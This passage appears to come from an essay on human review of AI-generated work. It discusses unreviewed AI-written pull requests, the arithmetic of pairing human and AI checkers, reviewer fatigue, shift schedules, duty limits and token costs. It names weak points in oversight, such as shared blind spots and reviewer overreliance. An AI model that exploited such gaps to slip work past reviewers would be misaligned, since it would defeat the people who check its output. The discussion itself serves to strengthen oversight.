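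Maintainers can also cope by reading less. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, as did 59.9% of the closed ones. Newcomers and occasional contributors who used AI got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although outsiders who didn't use AI waited longer. Some of these projects may be small ones where people merge their own work. But when an overburdened maintainer accepts a stranger's code without review, everyone who uses the program bears the risk.

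### Can other systems do the checking?

If people can't keep up, a second system could check the first. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If a person catches 80% of hazards, an AI catches 60%, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. Adding even a mediocre checker therefore cuts missed hazards by more than half, from 20% to 8%.

The calculation holds only if the AI's misses are unrelated to the person's. If the AI catches only hazards that the person would have caught anyway, 20% still get through. The benefit can also disappear if the person relies on the AI and becomes less careful. If they catch only 50%, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% get through, as many as they would have missed alone. This is a plausible risk, since in earlier experiments on rare targets, pairing two human searchers did not improve detection. Shared blind spots are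 even more likely when an AI checks work by the same model.

AI code review also gives people comments to check. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89% of developers check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. The study found no support for the idea that AI review gets rid of the problem of having too much code to review. It also can't show that AI review doesn't help, because developers with too much to review may be the ones who adopt it.

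Automated checking works best when a test can give a definite answer, such as whether a program runs. It doesn't determine whether a change was a good idea, or who is responsible when the checkers are wrong.

### Shifts and duty limits

Hospitals and control rooms deal with fatigue by having people take turns. An agent that runs all week works 168 hours, so watching it constantly takes about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. If they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour off, as in the version of Mackworth's experiment that prevented the decline in detection, it would take 8.4. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, to limit fatigue and overreliance.

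Shifts relieve fatigue, but even a rested reviewer will miss many errors because they are rare. One remedy that worked in visual search experiments was to mix in bursts of trials with frequent targets and tell people how they had done, though this also led to more false alarms. In code review a false alarm may take only a few minutes to discuss, so planting known errors could be worth trying. Shifts also require each new reviewer to learn what the last one knew.

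Aviation law limits pilots' duty hours because tired pilots are poor judges of their own impairment. The same argument applies equally to office workers who send prompts at midnight because they are enjoying it.

But an airline that runs out of rested pilots has to hire more or cancel flights, while a software company that runs out of rested reviewers can merge the code anyway. A duty limit for reviewers would therefore do little without a rule that some work can't go ahead until a person has checked it. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many pull requests people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which ones can skip human review.

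Limits on hours also wouldn't address most of what changed at that company. Developers were active about one extra day a month, and the share of their activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11%, but the load per reviewer doubled. A limit would have to cover how much a person checks in an hour as well as how long they work.

In a contest, limiting the hours of the side that tires only makes it easier to outlast. Limiting the side that doesn't tire makes more sense, for example by capping the number or length of submissions. The persuasion experiments suggest that this can work, since the AI lost its lead when it had to write short messages slowly. But a cap on the number of submissions also shuts out people with several honest complaints, and charging a fee instead burdens the poorest people most.

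### What endurance costs

A system that never tires still stops when the money or the processors run out. At the company He et al. studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19.

When both sides of a dispute use AI, the side with more to spend can keep going longer. Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could strengthen the companies, campaigns and governments that already have the most resources, but that cheap access could also help small charities compete with bigger ones.

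The price of tokens also affects when a pull request costs more to review than to write. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a pull request that cost $19 to write reaches that point after 19 minutes of review. If token prices fell by half, it would reach that point after nine and a half minutes.
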